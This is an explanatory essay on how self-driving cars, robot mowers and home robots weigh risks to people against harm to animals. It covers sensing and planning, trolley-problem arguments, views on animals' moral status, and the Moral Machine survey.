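# How autonomous vehicles and household robots trade off harm to people and animals

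## What the choices are and how a machine's can differ from a person's

Self-driving cars, robot lawnmowers, robot vacuum cleaners and home robots move among people and animals with nobody steering them. They can usually keep clear of everyone, but sometimes they cannot, or can do so only by putting somebody else at slightly more risk. Their software then determines who bears that risk. For example, a dog may run into the road in front of a car while another car follows close behind.

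When a dog runs into the road and another car is following closely, an autonomous car can brake gently, which poses little risk to the driver behind but may not save the dog. Braking hard gives the dog a better chance but makes a rear-end collision more likely. Swerving may also spare the dog, at some risk to people in the next lane, on the pavement or in the car itself. None of these outcomes is certain, since the dog may turn back and the driver behind may be alert. Bendel (2014), in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Animals*, identifies the close follower as the complication in automatic braking for animals, because duties to people and duties to the animal can then conflict.

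Official advice to human drivers differs on how hard to brake for an animal. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* tells them to brake firmly and not swerve, because swerving may cause a worse collision. South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *Animals* also rules out swerving, but tells drivers to brake slowly and sound the horn.

The animal's size also matters. A moose can kill the people in a car that hits it, so avoiding the moose and protecting the occupants usually require the same maneuver. The two aims are much more likely to conflict when the animal is a dog, a cat or a hedgehog.

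### Crash dilemmas and everyday trade-offs

Much of the writing on such choices starts from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think it is permissible to pull the switch but wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the same tram, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses the term for the puzzle of why people judge such cases differently, rather than for any one story. Writers on self-driving cars replace the tram with a car and the bystander with its software. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes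 a case in which a child runs out near a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

The tunnel case is a crash dilemma, in which some serious harm is unavoidable and the machine's movement determines who suffers it. Few drivers ever face one, but drivers constantly choose a speed, a position in the lane, a distance from the car ahead and a gap to leave beside a pedestrian. Goodall points out that each of these choices carries some risk of a crash. An everyday trade-off is a routine choice of this sort that shifts small risks between people and animals. For instance, driving slowly through a forest at dusk protects deer but makes the passengers' trip longer. The dog in the road can be either kind of case, depending on how far away it is when the car detects it.

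A car's choices in an emergency are connected to its choices in ordinary driving. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic redistributes risk among road users, and that a situation that is usually harmless will produce accidents if it occurs a million times. A rule of "hit the brakes" still distributes risk, because the car has already set its distances to everyone around it by the time it brakes.

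Everyday cases probably account for most of the harm to animals. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) cites 256,000 crashes with wildlife in the United States in 2000, about twice the number of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists combined. Bendel cites an estimate of a million animals killed on American roads every day. The two figures measure different things, and the gap between them would make sense if most of the animals killed are too small to cause damage that a driver would report.

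A household counterpart is a robot mower that meets a hedgehog at dusk, which curls up instead of running away. The mower can stop, turn aside, or carry on if its software doesn't register the hedgehog as an obstacle. Stopping poses almost no risk to people, so the owner mostly gives up convenience and might have to run the mower only in daylight or pay more for an extra sensor. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers supplemented by online videos and expert interviews, reports experiments in which many robot mowers failed to detect hedgehogs and injured them. Indoors, stopping can put people at risk. For example, a home robot carrying a hot pan may spill it on the person next to it if it stops suddenly for a cat.

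### From sensing to movement

An automated driving system is the software and sensors that do all the driving within set conditions, with no human expected to watch the road. Many times a second, it senses its surroundings, classifies what it has detected, predicts where each thing will go, scores the car's possible movements and carries out the one with the best score. Robot mowers and vacuum cleaners run simpler versions of this process, sometimes sensing their surroundings with little more than a bump sensor. Some newer driving systems use one neural network to do several of the steps. Any step can lead to an animal being harmed, and at most steps this can happen without anyone having weighed the animal's life against anything else.

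The first choice is which sensors to use, and it already favours some animals over others. Cars use cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), infrared and ultrasound. Bendel would add microphones that pick up animals, including at frequencies humans cannot hear, but accepts that such a machine cannot recognise snails and insects. Tran and colleagues mention Volvo's Large Animal Detection System, which uses radar and machine learning to find and respond to large animals. Carmakers have an obvious reason to start with large animals, because these endanger the occupants, but a detector tuned to moose does little to protect a cat. Not knowing an animal's habits can have a similar effect. One expert in the same review had used thermal cameras to work with cassowaries, which are large flightless birds, before finding out that they are not active at night.

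Next the software labels what the sensors have detected, usually with a degree of confidence. Tran and colleagues found online videos in which the screen inside a Tesla showed a deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. The cars were running Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance package that left a human responsible for watching the road. The videos are limited evidence of how the driving software labelled the deer, because the screen may not match what that software uses. Another Tesla, for example, steered around a dead animal that never appeared on its display. Labels matter wherever the software treats different kinds of object differently. It would give a deer labelled as a pedestrian the same protection as a person, but would not protect a hedgehog labelled as a clump of grass. Some designs don't make such distinctions. The safety standard for personal care robots, EN ISO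 13482:2014, classes both bystanders and animals as "safety-related objects", which makes them equivalent to static obstacles.

An engineer among the experts said that animals' movements are harder to predict than people's. The difficulty varies by species. Kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts, while cassowaries tend to keep to set paths. For dogs, it also depends on whether they are on a lead. A wrong prediction can kill an animal even when the sensors have detected it. Tran and colleagues describe a case in which a car run by Waymo, a company that operates robotaxis (self-driving taxis), killed a small dog that the system had detected. Neither the car nor its safety driver braked, and Waymo's spokesperson said that the dog's path had made the collision difficult to avoid.

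The planner is the part of the software that scores possible movements with a formula called the cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent in which a car waits behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and the software must decide whether to move into the left lane for a better look. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which multiply to a penalty of 1. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. The numbers are illustrative, and there is no sign that any car used them. The example lists risks involving trucks, oncoming vehicles, pedestrians and lost sensor data, but none involving animals, so software that used the list unchanged would add nothing to the score for running over a dog.

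A planner's choices also depend on whose risk it counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that most planners count risk from the car's own perspective or assume that it is the same for everyone, and that reducing risk measured in either way can increase the risk to other road users. In that study, the planner that balanced everyone's risk lowered total risk the most, but accepted slightly more risk for its own car. The choice of whose risk to count seems to matter even more for animals. A cat poses almost no danger to a car, so a planner that counts only danger to the car has almost no reason to avoid the cat.

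Last, the brakes and steering have to carry out the chosen movement. Engineers limit how sharply a car may brake or turn, partly for the passengers' comfort, and those limits also apply to an emergency stop for an animal unless someone has made an exception. Physics limits the car too. Goodall gives three seconds as the time a passenger car needs to stop from 100 km/h, and describes "inevitable collision states", in which every possible movement ends in a crash. On a real road, a planner can make these states less likely, mostly by slowing down earlier, but it can't rule them out. Whether the car hits an animal may therefore depend more on its earlier speed than on anything the software computes once the animal appears.

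### How a machine's choice differs from a driver's

A driver who meets the dog reacts instantly and largely by reflex. Engineers settle an automated car's response in advance, sometimes years before the crash. This is true even where nobody has written a rule about dogs and the software has learned from recordings of human driving, because the company still chooses the recordings, tests the result and decides to release it. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that the trolley problem is an imperfect guide partly because the bystander at the switch decides alone and on the spot, while many people share in programming a car, with time to think and legal responsibility to consider. Having more time also leaves those people with fewer excuses. Singer and Tse, in *AI ethics*, see self-driving cars as a possible solution to the problem of drivers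 hitting animals, and one that brings "new responsibilities".

A driver's habit affects one car, whereas a company's software runs in every car of its fleet. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich says in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that "algorithms become policy." Goodall gives an example from another patent, in which a car between a large truck and a small car keeps nearer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm overall. The difference would be unnoticeable on any one trip, but over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without any of them having agreed to it. Small risks would add up in the same way if a fleet passed a little too close to dogs on the verge.

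Repetition also makes mistakes easier to correct, since one update can change the behaviour of every car. If the planner explicitly scores its options, investigators can trace why the car moved as it did, which they cannot do with a driver's reflexes. One expert in the review by Tran and colleagues imagined animal avoidance as a button that somebody could turn on or off. The button would make the trade-off visible, but a delivery firm could turn it off to go faster even if more animals died, so the expert wanted regulators to oversee it.

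An automated car and a human driver can each notice things the other misses. The car can watch all sides at once, works well in the dark with infrared or lidar, and does not get tired. But a person who sees a child holding an empty lead can guess that a dog is nearby. Animals respond to drivers, not only to cars, and a driverless car gives them no driver to respond to. One of the experts recalled a guide dog barking at a driver who had stopped short at a crossing.

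A driver who thinks an animal may have gone under the car can get out and look, or ask a passer-by. An empty robotaxi has only its sensors and whatever remote help its company can give. This limitation drew wide attention after a Waymo car killed KitKat, a San Francisco cat, in 2025. A mower working alone in a garden has much the same limitation.

### Moral status and three rules

What a machine ought to do about the dog depends partly on how much the dog matters. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) explain in *AI Ethics Guidelines* that mistreating an animal can wrong the animal itself, whereas smashing a computer may wrong its owner. Like many philosophers, they base moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Moral status alone does not determine how much an animal counts against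 a person. Some people accept that animals have moral status but ignore their interests in practice, while others think animals and humans are owed equal consideration.

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight solely because of its species. Putting people first is not necessarily speciesist, since someone might defend it on other grounds, for example that a human death cuts short more plans and leaves more people bereaved.

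Designers can turn these views into at least three rules. One is strict human priority, under which even a small reduction in risk to humans outranks any harm to animals. Germany's ethics code for automated driving comes close to this. As Tran and colleagues describe it, systems must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. Preventing injury is a narrower aim than removing every small risk, though, and which aim a programmer chooses matters a good deal.

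A weighted-harm method multiplies each possible harm by its probability and by a weight for the kind of victim, adds up the results for each possible movement, and picks the movement with the lowest total. The patent's penalties work roughly this way, and a designer could add a penalty for harming dogs.

A risk threshold lets the machine protect an animal as long as the added risk to humans stays below a fixed limit. Goodall mentions the common-sense view that a car should "avoid the cat if safe to do so", which reads like a threshold rule whose limit nobody has yet stated.

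In the earlier example of the dog, with a second car close behind, strict human priority, read literally, forbids hard braking if it adds any net risk to people, which it nearly always will with a car that close. Weighted harm may allow it, depending on the weight given to a dog and the chance of a rear-end collision. If that weight is high enough, the car would accept a real danger to a person. A threshold rule allows hard braking only if the added risk to people stays within the limit, whether there is one dog in the road or ten.

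## Philosophical arguments about crash dilemmas and the weight of animals

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car that cannot avoid a crash always has one safest option, which is to brake as hard as possible in a straight line, whatever is in front of it. If that is right, the choice among these rules matters much less, and designers can leave aside how much a dog is worth, at least in emergencies. Other philosophers object to trolley cases on different grounds, and some defend them. If the defenders are even partly right, designers also have to ask how much an animal should count against a person.

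### Braking in a straight line

Davnall considers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether or not it swerves, with no other vehicle involved. The argument begins with how tyres grip the road. While a wheel rolls, the patch of rubber touching the road isn't sliding, so static friction holds it. If the wheel locks or slides, the weaker kinetic friction acts instead. A tyre can supply only so much grip before it slides, and Davnall compares this limit to a budget that braking and steering share. A car that swerves has less grip left for braking, so it either hits something at a higher speed or exceeds the limit and skids.

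Both outcomes are dangerous. Davnall cites Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian's risk of dying in a 50 km/h impact was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A skidding car may also spin and hit something sideways, where it has no crumple zone to protect the people inside. Davnall cites figures from D. C. Richards that put a driver's risk of dying in a 30 mph crash at 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact on the driver's side.

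Davnall argues that a car has too little information to tell whether swerving is worth the danger, even when it would otherwise hit a crowd. Its sensors detect a crowd from the side and may miss the people at the back. They may not show whether a verge hides a ditch, and the car can't predict whether children in the road will jump back onto the pavement, into the path of the swerve. Some of the dilemmas in the literature depend on whether the pedestrians are drunk, which a car could determine only by constantly collecting data on everybody. Since every car of a model runs the same software, Davnall asks which general policy is safest, rather than which movement would have turned out best on one occasion.

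Other road users also expect cars to brake. Under Rule 118 of the UK's Highway Code, drivers should brake immediately in an emergency without locking the wheels. Davnall says this principle guided much of the argument.

Davnall's physics is mostly right, but it overstates how much gentle steering reduces braking. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, but Davnall describes them as added together. A car that uses 60% of its grip to steer still has 80% for braking, not the 40% that simple addition would give. Bends are another difficulty, because a car that brakes in a straight line on a bend will leave its lane. Davnall answers that cars take sharp bends slowly, which leaves them enough grip to steer and brake together, and that an automated car could slow down further where lanes are narrow. This is a fair answer,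 but it changes the rule to something more like "brake hard and stay in your lane".

### When the obstacle is an animal

Davnall's argument against violent swerves is even stronger for animals than for people. If a swerve is too dangerous to make for a child, it is also too dangerous to make for a cat, and a car should not mount a pavement to save a squirrel. This holds on any view that gives a human at least as much weight as an animal.

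The argument is weaker where a small movement would be enough. Davnall assumes that the car will hit something either way, but a car may be able to move its wheels out of a toad's path without leaving its lane. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, needs about 12 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If it uses 60% of its grip to steer, it moves half a metre sideways in about half a second and travels about 6 metres in that time. If the toad is 8 metres ahead and the car brakes in a straight line, the wheel reaches the toad at about 30 km/h. Slowing from 50 to 30 would make a collision much less harmful to a pedestrian but wouldn't help a toad, whereas the half-metre shift might save it. This rough calculation assumes that the car has detected the toad. It also ignores the time tyres take to build up sideways force and the need to straighten up afterwards,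 so the real margin is smaller.

Davnall accepts that the rule is harder to defend when a second vehicle is following closely, because hard braking directly increases the risk of a rear-end collision. Davnall expects most such crashes to be fairly mild, since the two vehicles start at about the same speed and the boot absorbs some of the impact, and adds that the driver behind is normally at fault. But whiplash can be severe, regardless of who is at fault.

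In Davnall's example, a tarpaulin blows in front of a car that has a large truck close behind it. Judged by the outcome alone, the car should brake no harder than the truck can, even if that means driving over the tarpaulin. But Davnall is reluctant to allow this, because the software would then have to judge which objects are worth hitting, and every car of that model would make the same mistakes. Davnall tentatively concludes that a policy of emergency stops is worth considering even in this case.

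A car can drive over a squirrel or the tarpaulin with little danger to the people inside, but driving over the squirrel kills it. Braking fully for every squirrel puts the people behind the car at risk, while braking gently means valuing the squirrel less than avoiding that risk. Designers therefore have to decide how much weight to give the squirrel, even if they choose zero. Davnall's point about missing information is weaker here, because telling a squirrel from a person is usually much easier than telling a drunk pedestrian from a sober one. Still, mistaking a crawling child for a dog would be far worse than the opposite mistake, so there is good reason to brake hard whenever the classification is uncertain.

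Davnall prefers a frontal impact partly because the front of a car is built to absorb it, but it may give less protection against very large animals. A moose has long legs, so the bonnet may pass underneath while the body hits the windscreen. Braking is probably still the best policy, since a car that swerves may hit something beside the road, but hitting a moose head-on is much less safe than the general figures for frontal crashes suggest.

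### What trolley cases leave out

Nyholm and Smids doubt the comparison with trolley cases, partly because a lone bystander makes the decision in a trolley case, while a team of programmers decides how a car will respond. Another reason is that trolley cases stipulate who will die, whereas a designer has only probabilities. In their own example, a heavy truck veers towards a car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by swerving towards an elderly pedestrian. Davnall notes that they first say the pedestrian will die and then correct this to "most likely".

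They also point to responsibility. Nyholm recalls that students who hear about the man on the footbridge often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing him. Teachers tell them to set the question aside, but a carmaker can't. Nyholm also reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both think that people who recklessly create a danger may have to bear more of it, whereas trolley cases usually treat everyone as equally innocent. A dog's owner may be reckless in letting it run loose near a road, but it seems harsh to count that fault against the dog, which cannot itself be reckless.

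Goodall's alternative is risk management, the method behind the penalties in the Google patent. Under this method, a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected toll of one death. Goodall likes risk management partly because it always produces a decision. Ranked rules can lead to very bad decisions. Under one proposed ranking, a car must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall points out that such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle instead of braking and having a minor collision.

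Goodall still uses trolley cases as a test. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that only minimises harm will always hit the one with the helmet, which penalises people for being careful. Goodall therefore wants moral limits on harm minimisation, and borrows questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about who runs a risk, who benefits from it and who decides. Animals such as deer run the risk of being hit, but they get nothing from the road and have no say in how people use it.

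Himmelreich goes further and calls extreme situations "a distraction". One of his reasons, as Nyholm summarises it, is that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make any meaningful choice. This seems overstated. In the toad example the car has about half a second, and a planner can compare many movements in that time. The car is limited by a lack of grip and information rather than by a lack of time to choose.

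Himmelreich's other argument is better. Cars constantly encounter pedestrian crossings and left turns, and how they handle them affects everyone in a city, so the city has to agree on an answer. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes the same point, arguing that trolley cases treat a question as purely moral when it also needs political agreement and a legal framework. But deer and cats can't vote, so their interests count in that agreement only as far as voters care about them.

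Mundane situations do not remove the need to weigh animals either. Slowing from 80 to 60 km/h on a ten-kilometre road through a forest takes an extra two and a half minutes, and somebody has to decide whether protecting deer justifies the delay. This choice, however, comes early enough to prevent the emergency. Nyholm mentions the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whom to save with a single lifeboat and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Lower speeds and roadside fences could similarly prevent dilemmas involving deer.

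### What trolley cases are still good for

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments that trolley cases have little or no relevance. One of them, the "Not Going to Happen Argument", holds that such cases are too unlikely to matter. As Nyholm explains, Keeling replies that the cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, which is useful even though it doesn't describe every real gas. They are meant to clarify what people care about. To find out whether ownership matters, for example, someone can imagine a car that must hit either a pet dog or a stray, with everything else equal, though this would almost never happen on a real road.

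Davnall rejects the philosopher Derek Parfit's recommendation to ask first what would be right if all the facts were known, and only then how to deal with risk. Davnall uses Barbara Fried's example of a city considering whether to build a sports stadium. Large building projects carry some risk of killing workers. If the choice were between a few lives and a lot of entertainment, no city could justify a stadium. The city instead has to decide how much to spend on keeping the workers safe, and it cannot do that by first leaving out the risk.

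Keeling and Davnall both seem partly right. Idealised cases can show which features matter, such as ownership or the ability to suffer, but they are little help in judging how much risk is acceptable. Nearly everyone would let a dog die if this were certain to save a person, but it doesn't follow that they would do so to spare somebody a one-in-a-billion risk. A planner deals with risks much more often than with certainties.

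Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, also argue that crash dilemmas need discussion because a car will react somehow in an unavoidable crash, even if nobody has explicitly programmed that reaction. According to Nyholm, they find a useful distinction in the early trolley literature between people who are involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. This distinction is hard to apply to a deer, because it is standing in the road but never agreed to take part in traffic.

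Surveying people about trolley cases is also different from using the cases to sharpen an argument. The researchers behind the Moral Machine, a huge online survey of crash dilemmas, argue that people won't accept cars whose priorities they reject. John Harris, another critic whom Nyholm discusses, replies that gut reactions to cartoons are no basis for decisions about life and death. Gut reactions may be even less reliable about animals. Singer and Tse reject the assumption that most people normally behave ethically, since most people buy factory-farmed products. They think software that learns from human approval will also learn human prejudice against animals.

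### Three views of how much an animal counts

*Seen but overlooked* (2026) describes an apparent consensus that animals' interests matter at least to some extent, and cites animal welfare laws as evidence. The debate is over how much they matter when people are also at risk.

Defenders of strict human priority can accept that a dog's death is bad. Their best argument is that the other people on the road never agreed to run a risk for somebody else's dog. A company that programs its cars to brake hard for dogs imposes that risk on thousands of strangers. Strict priority is also easy to explain, and it prevents any number of animals from outweighing a person. If a dog counted for a thousandth of a person, 1,001 dogs would outweigh a child, which many people would find repugnant.

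One objection is that if humans come first because they are rational, people with severe mental impairments should lose that priority, and almost nobody believes they should. Coghlan and colleagues use the same example against the claim that only rational beings have moral value. A defender can say that priority rests on the ties between humans, not on rationality. But ties usually justify only giving someone extra weight. For example, a parent may save their own child first, but may not ignore every harm to other people's children to spare their own a slight risk.

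Coghlan and colleagues also discuss what the philosopher Mary Midgley called "relative dismissal", the habit of granting that animals matter and then ignoring them in practice. Midgley thought this habit often came from treating compassion as a scarce fluid. Coghlan and colleagues reply that early campaigners for animals also campaigned for women and children. This is a good answer to the worry that sympathy for animals leaves less for people, but it doesn't help decide what a car should do when a truck is two metres behind and braking for an animal could cause a crash.

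A graded view gives each animal a weight that depends on its sentience or mental capacities. A person who dies loses decades of plans and relationships, and a dog loses several years of pleasure, while a beetle may lose nothing it could have experienced. The view fits common judgements. Coghlan and colleagues think that badly injuring a dog is much worse than badly injuring a jellyfish, assuming that jellyfish feel nothing, and that convenience cannot justify harming the dog. Graded weights are also easy to put into software once chosen, but there is no agreed way to measure the capacities or convert them into numbers.

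The more serious objection is that the same reasoning would justify ranking people by their mental capacities. Designers can prevent this by giving every human the same weight, but they would then need a reason to rank animals this way but not people. One possible reason is that equal status protects people from companies and officials who might otherwise rank them, while ranking dogs above beetles creates no such danger.

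Singer and Tse defend equal consideration of similar interests. If a cut hurts an animal as much as it would hurt a person, the two pains count equally. Lives can still differ in value, since some beings may have a stronger interest in continuing to live. Someone who accepts equal consideration can therefore save a person before a dog, for much the same reasons as someone who uses graded weights. The two would disagree if the person using graded weights discounted a dog's pain merely because the dog has simpler thoughts.

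Pain matters a great deal on roads because many animals don't die at once. Singer and Tse point out that a car may crush only an animal's lower body. Other animals have internal injuries and may drag themselves to the roadside, where they may suffer for hours or days. Singer and Tse think a car that cannot avoid an animal should kill it instantly rather than wound it fatally. This conflicts with Davnall's rule, since late braking may turn a quick death into a slow one. But it is hard to imagine a designer programming a car to hit an animal faster, and braking at least gives the animal some chance to escape. Singer and Tse also make a more practical proposal, that machines should detect, record and report the harm they do to animals, which might bring help to an injured one.

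### Pets and wild animals

A dog and a fox probably have similar capacities, so equal consideration and graded weights both give them the same protection for their own sakes. But the dog's owner will also grieve for it, which is a further harm. Followed strictly, this reasoning protects a much-loved dog more than a stray, and perhaps a lonely person's only companion more than a family's third cat. A car can't learn such things about owners without the sort of intrusive data collection that Davnall warns about.

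Another reason to favour the dog, Coghlan and colleagues suggest, is that people may owe more to animals that are their companions or that depend on humans to survive. This clearly applies to the dog's owner, but less clearly to a carmaker, which has no relationship with either animal. The fox also has a claim of its own if people built the road through its territory. The case for giving pets extra weight therefore looks weak on the road. It is much stronger in a home, because the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner also has duties to the cat living there.

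Strict human priority ranks harm to the dog or the fox below any risk to human safety, but it doesn't rank the two animals against each other. If the owner's grief counted as harm to a human, the rule would give pets some protection. Defenders would probably limit the rule to bodily harm, because otherwise a car might have to endanger a stranger to spare an owner distress.

### Insects and crabs

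Cars kill insects on almost every summer drive, so even a tiny weight for each insect could add up to a large total. Suppose a designer thinks that a beetle has a 10% chance of being sentient and would, if sentient, count for a thousandth of a dog. Ten thousand beetles then count for as much as one dog. These figures are invented, but with any figures above zero, some number of beetles would count for as much as a dog. The designer can avoid this result only by giving beetles no weight or by refusing to add small harms together.

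Singer and Tse hold that all vertebrates and some invertebrates can feel pain and pleasure. Their hardest case is the crab migration in places such as Christmas Island, where tens or even hundreds of millions of crabs may cross the roads. A short drive can kill or injure hundreds. They argue that a self-driving car should refuse to drive over the crabs even where the law allows it, because the number of crabs at risk outweighs the doubt about whether they are sentient. The island's authorities already close some roads during the migration.

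Singer and Tse don't press the same argument for insects. If insects are sentient, the only truly ethical response in some places might be not to drive there. But few people would buy a car that refused to take them where they wanted to go, and the more ethical manufacturers would lose sales to their competitors. Singer and Tse therefore recommend starting with animals that cars can easily identify. They add that considering more animals could increase the computation exponentially, when the car may have less than a second to respond. The argument about computation is less convincing, since a planner could treat a road covered in crabs as one obstacle.

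This is a large concession, but it doesn't contradict their principle, which is about what matters rather than what manufacturers can sell. Coghlan and colleagues similarly allow that people who write ethics guidelines may settle for a moderate position to win support. The drawback is that the animals a camera can easily identify are not necessarily the ones that suffer most.

Strict human priority allows more protection for the crabs than one might expect, because it gives only human safety, not human convenience, priority over animals. If waiting for the crabs to cross endangers nobody, the rule allows designers to make the car wait, even for hours.

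### A certain animal death against a tiny human risk

A car that gives strict priority to human safety would let a dog die even if braking hard would certainly save it and add only a one-in-a-billion chance of death for the driver behind. Yet people don't treat human safety as priceless in other traffic decisions. Goodall cites 2015 guidance in which the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of travel time at $13.30 per person. At those rates, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth slightly less than one cent, or about two and a half seconds of one person's journey. If a society accepts this risk to save three seconds, it is hard to argue that saving a dog never justifies it.

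A defender of strict priority might answer that travellers who save time mostly bear the risk themselves, while the driver behind gains nothing when the dog survives. This is partly right, but drivers constantly put others at risk for their own convenience, and this driver chose to follow closely. The defender could instead limit strict priority to serious risks, which would turn it into a threshold rule.

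Equal consideration would almost certainly favour the dog in this case, since its interest in living is much stronger than anyone's interest in avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk. So would any plausible graded weight. Graded views run into trouble with larger risks. If a dog counts for a thousandth of a person, a car should accept almost a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone to be sure of saving the dog, which few people would agree to. Reducing the dog's weight to a millionth lowers the acceptable risk to one in a million, but at the department's rate it values the dog's life at $9.40, which seems far too low.

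The department's figure of $9.4 million is meant for small risks spread over many people, and paying it doesn't entitle anyone to kill. Goodall therefore suggests that the weight of a human life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Goodall didn't have dogs in mind, but a planner that followed this suggestion could accept a tiny risk to a person to save a dog and still refuse a substantial one, without needing a sharp limit between them.

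Small risks also add up across a fleet. If its cars braked hard for animals ten million times a year, a one-in-a-billion risk of killing a person each time would cause about one human death per century, and a one-in-a-million risk would cause about ten a year. Both risks look negligible for a single car, so a designer has to set the limit based on the whole fleet.

Singer and Tse address their argument to everyone who thinks that animals matter to some extent, not only to people who accept equal consideration. They cite an estimate that vehicles kill between 89 million and 340 million birds a year on American roads. Self-driving cars could greatly reduce the number of animals killed, but only if designers build them to do so. Singer and Tse searched for systems explicitly intended to protect animals on the road and found none for animals other than dogs, cats and those large enough to damage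 the car. They argue that killing animals on the road was always a moral problem, and that people have less excuse once a machine can prevent many of the deaths with little burden on humans. This is their reply to the objection that automation creates no new problem because human drivers have always killed animals.

They also worry that if early self-driving cars treat animals the way human drivers do, people will come to accept this as normal and it will be hard to change. This is probably a more serious problem for sensors than for software, because a company can update every car's planning software overnight, but a car built without a sensor that can detect a hedgehog in the dark will probably never get one.

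## Surveys of what people want vehicles to do

When surveys make people choose between killing a human and killing a pet, most spare the human. The largest such survey is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill after its brakes had failed. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Of the nine preferences it measured, the strongest was for sparing humans over pets. This is good evidence about crash dilemmas in which somebody is certain to die, but a poor guide to everyday trade-offs, because participants were not asked how much risk to people would be acceptable to save an animal.

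### How the website built its dilemmas

In each dilemma the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed everyone in one group and spared everyone in the other. Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty characters: a man, a woman, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors saw the characters as small icons and could click for a written description.

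Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of six factors (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status) and one that was completely random. In every dilemma, the software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This allowed about 26 million different dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

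For a species dilemma, the software put one to five pets on one side and the same number of humans on the other. One visitor might have to choose between a dog and a doctor, and another between three cats and a group of a boy, an executive and a criminal. Number dilemmas started with two identical groups and added extra characters, which could be pets, to one of them.

Participants selected themselves, since anyone could visit the site and share a summary of their choices afterwards. Only 27% of those who gave their details were women, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, and the strongest effects hardly changed. The shortage of women and older people therefore probably didn't produce the species result. But reweighting assumes that older women who visited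 the site think like those who didn't, which might be wrong.

Some of the data are also noisy. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, reanalysed about 15 million of the decisions, all of them between two groups of pedestrians. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and an executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. More than 99% of the 649 people who answered it chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. Agrawal and colleagues treat the odd result as noise. One bad item can hardly affect an average over millions of answers, but it is a good reason not to read much into any single dilemma.

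### What the average effect measures

Awad and colleagues report each preference as an average marginal component effect. This is the average change in the chance that respondents spare a character when one attribute changes and the others vary at random.

Suppose 100 people each judge one dilemma between a man and a dog. For 50 people, the car is heading for the dog, and 45 of them leave it on course. For the other 50, it is heading for the man, and 35 of them make it swerve and hit the dog. Altogether, 80 people spare the man and 20 spare the dog, so the effect of being human is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Sixty people leave the car on course (45 who spare the man and 15 who spare the dog) and 40 make it swerve, so the effect of staying on course is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

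Every species dilemma had humans on one side and pets on the other, so the effect converts directly into a share of choices. An effect of 0 means that respondents spared the humans half of the time, and an effect of 0.60 means that they spared them 80% of the time. An effect of 0.60 does not mean that a dog counts for 40% of a person, and it does not show how much people agree with each other. Four-fifths of respondents might always spare the human while the rest always spare the dog, or everyone might usually spare the human.

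### How strongly people preferred humans

Awad and colleagues give the effect of age as 0.49, so respondents spared the younger group about three times in four. They show the effects of species and number only on a chart, where species has the largest effect, followed by number and then age. Respondents therefore spared the humans in more than three-quarters of the species dilemmas. Respondents cared much less about whether the car had to swerve, choosing to stay on course 53% of the time, an effect of 0.06.

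The chart ranks species above number partly because of the study's design, so it does not show that people care more about species than about how many die. The species dilemmas analysed never set pets against pets or humans against humans. Awad and colleagues explain that including such cases in equal proportion would halve the species effect but leave the number effect unchanged.

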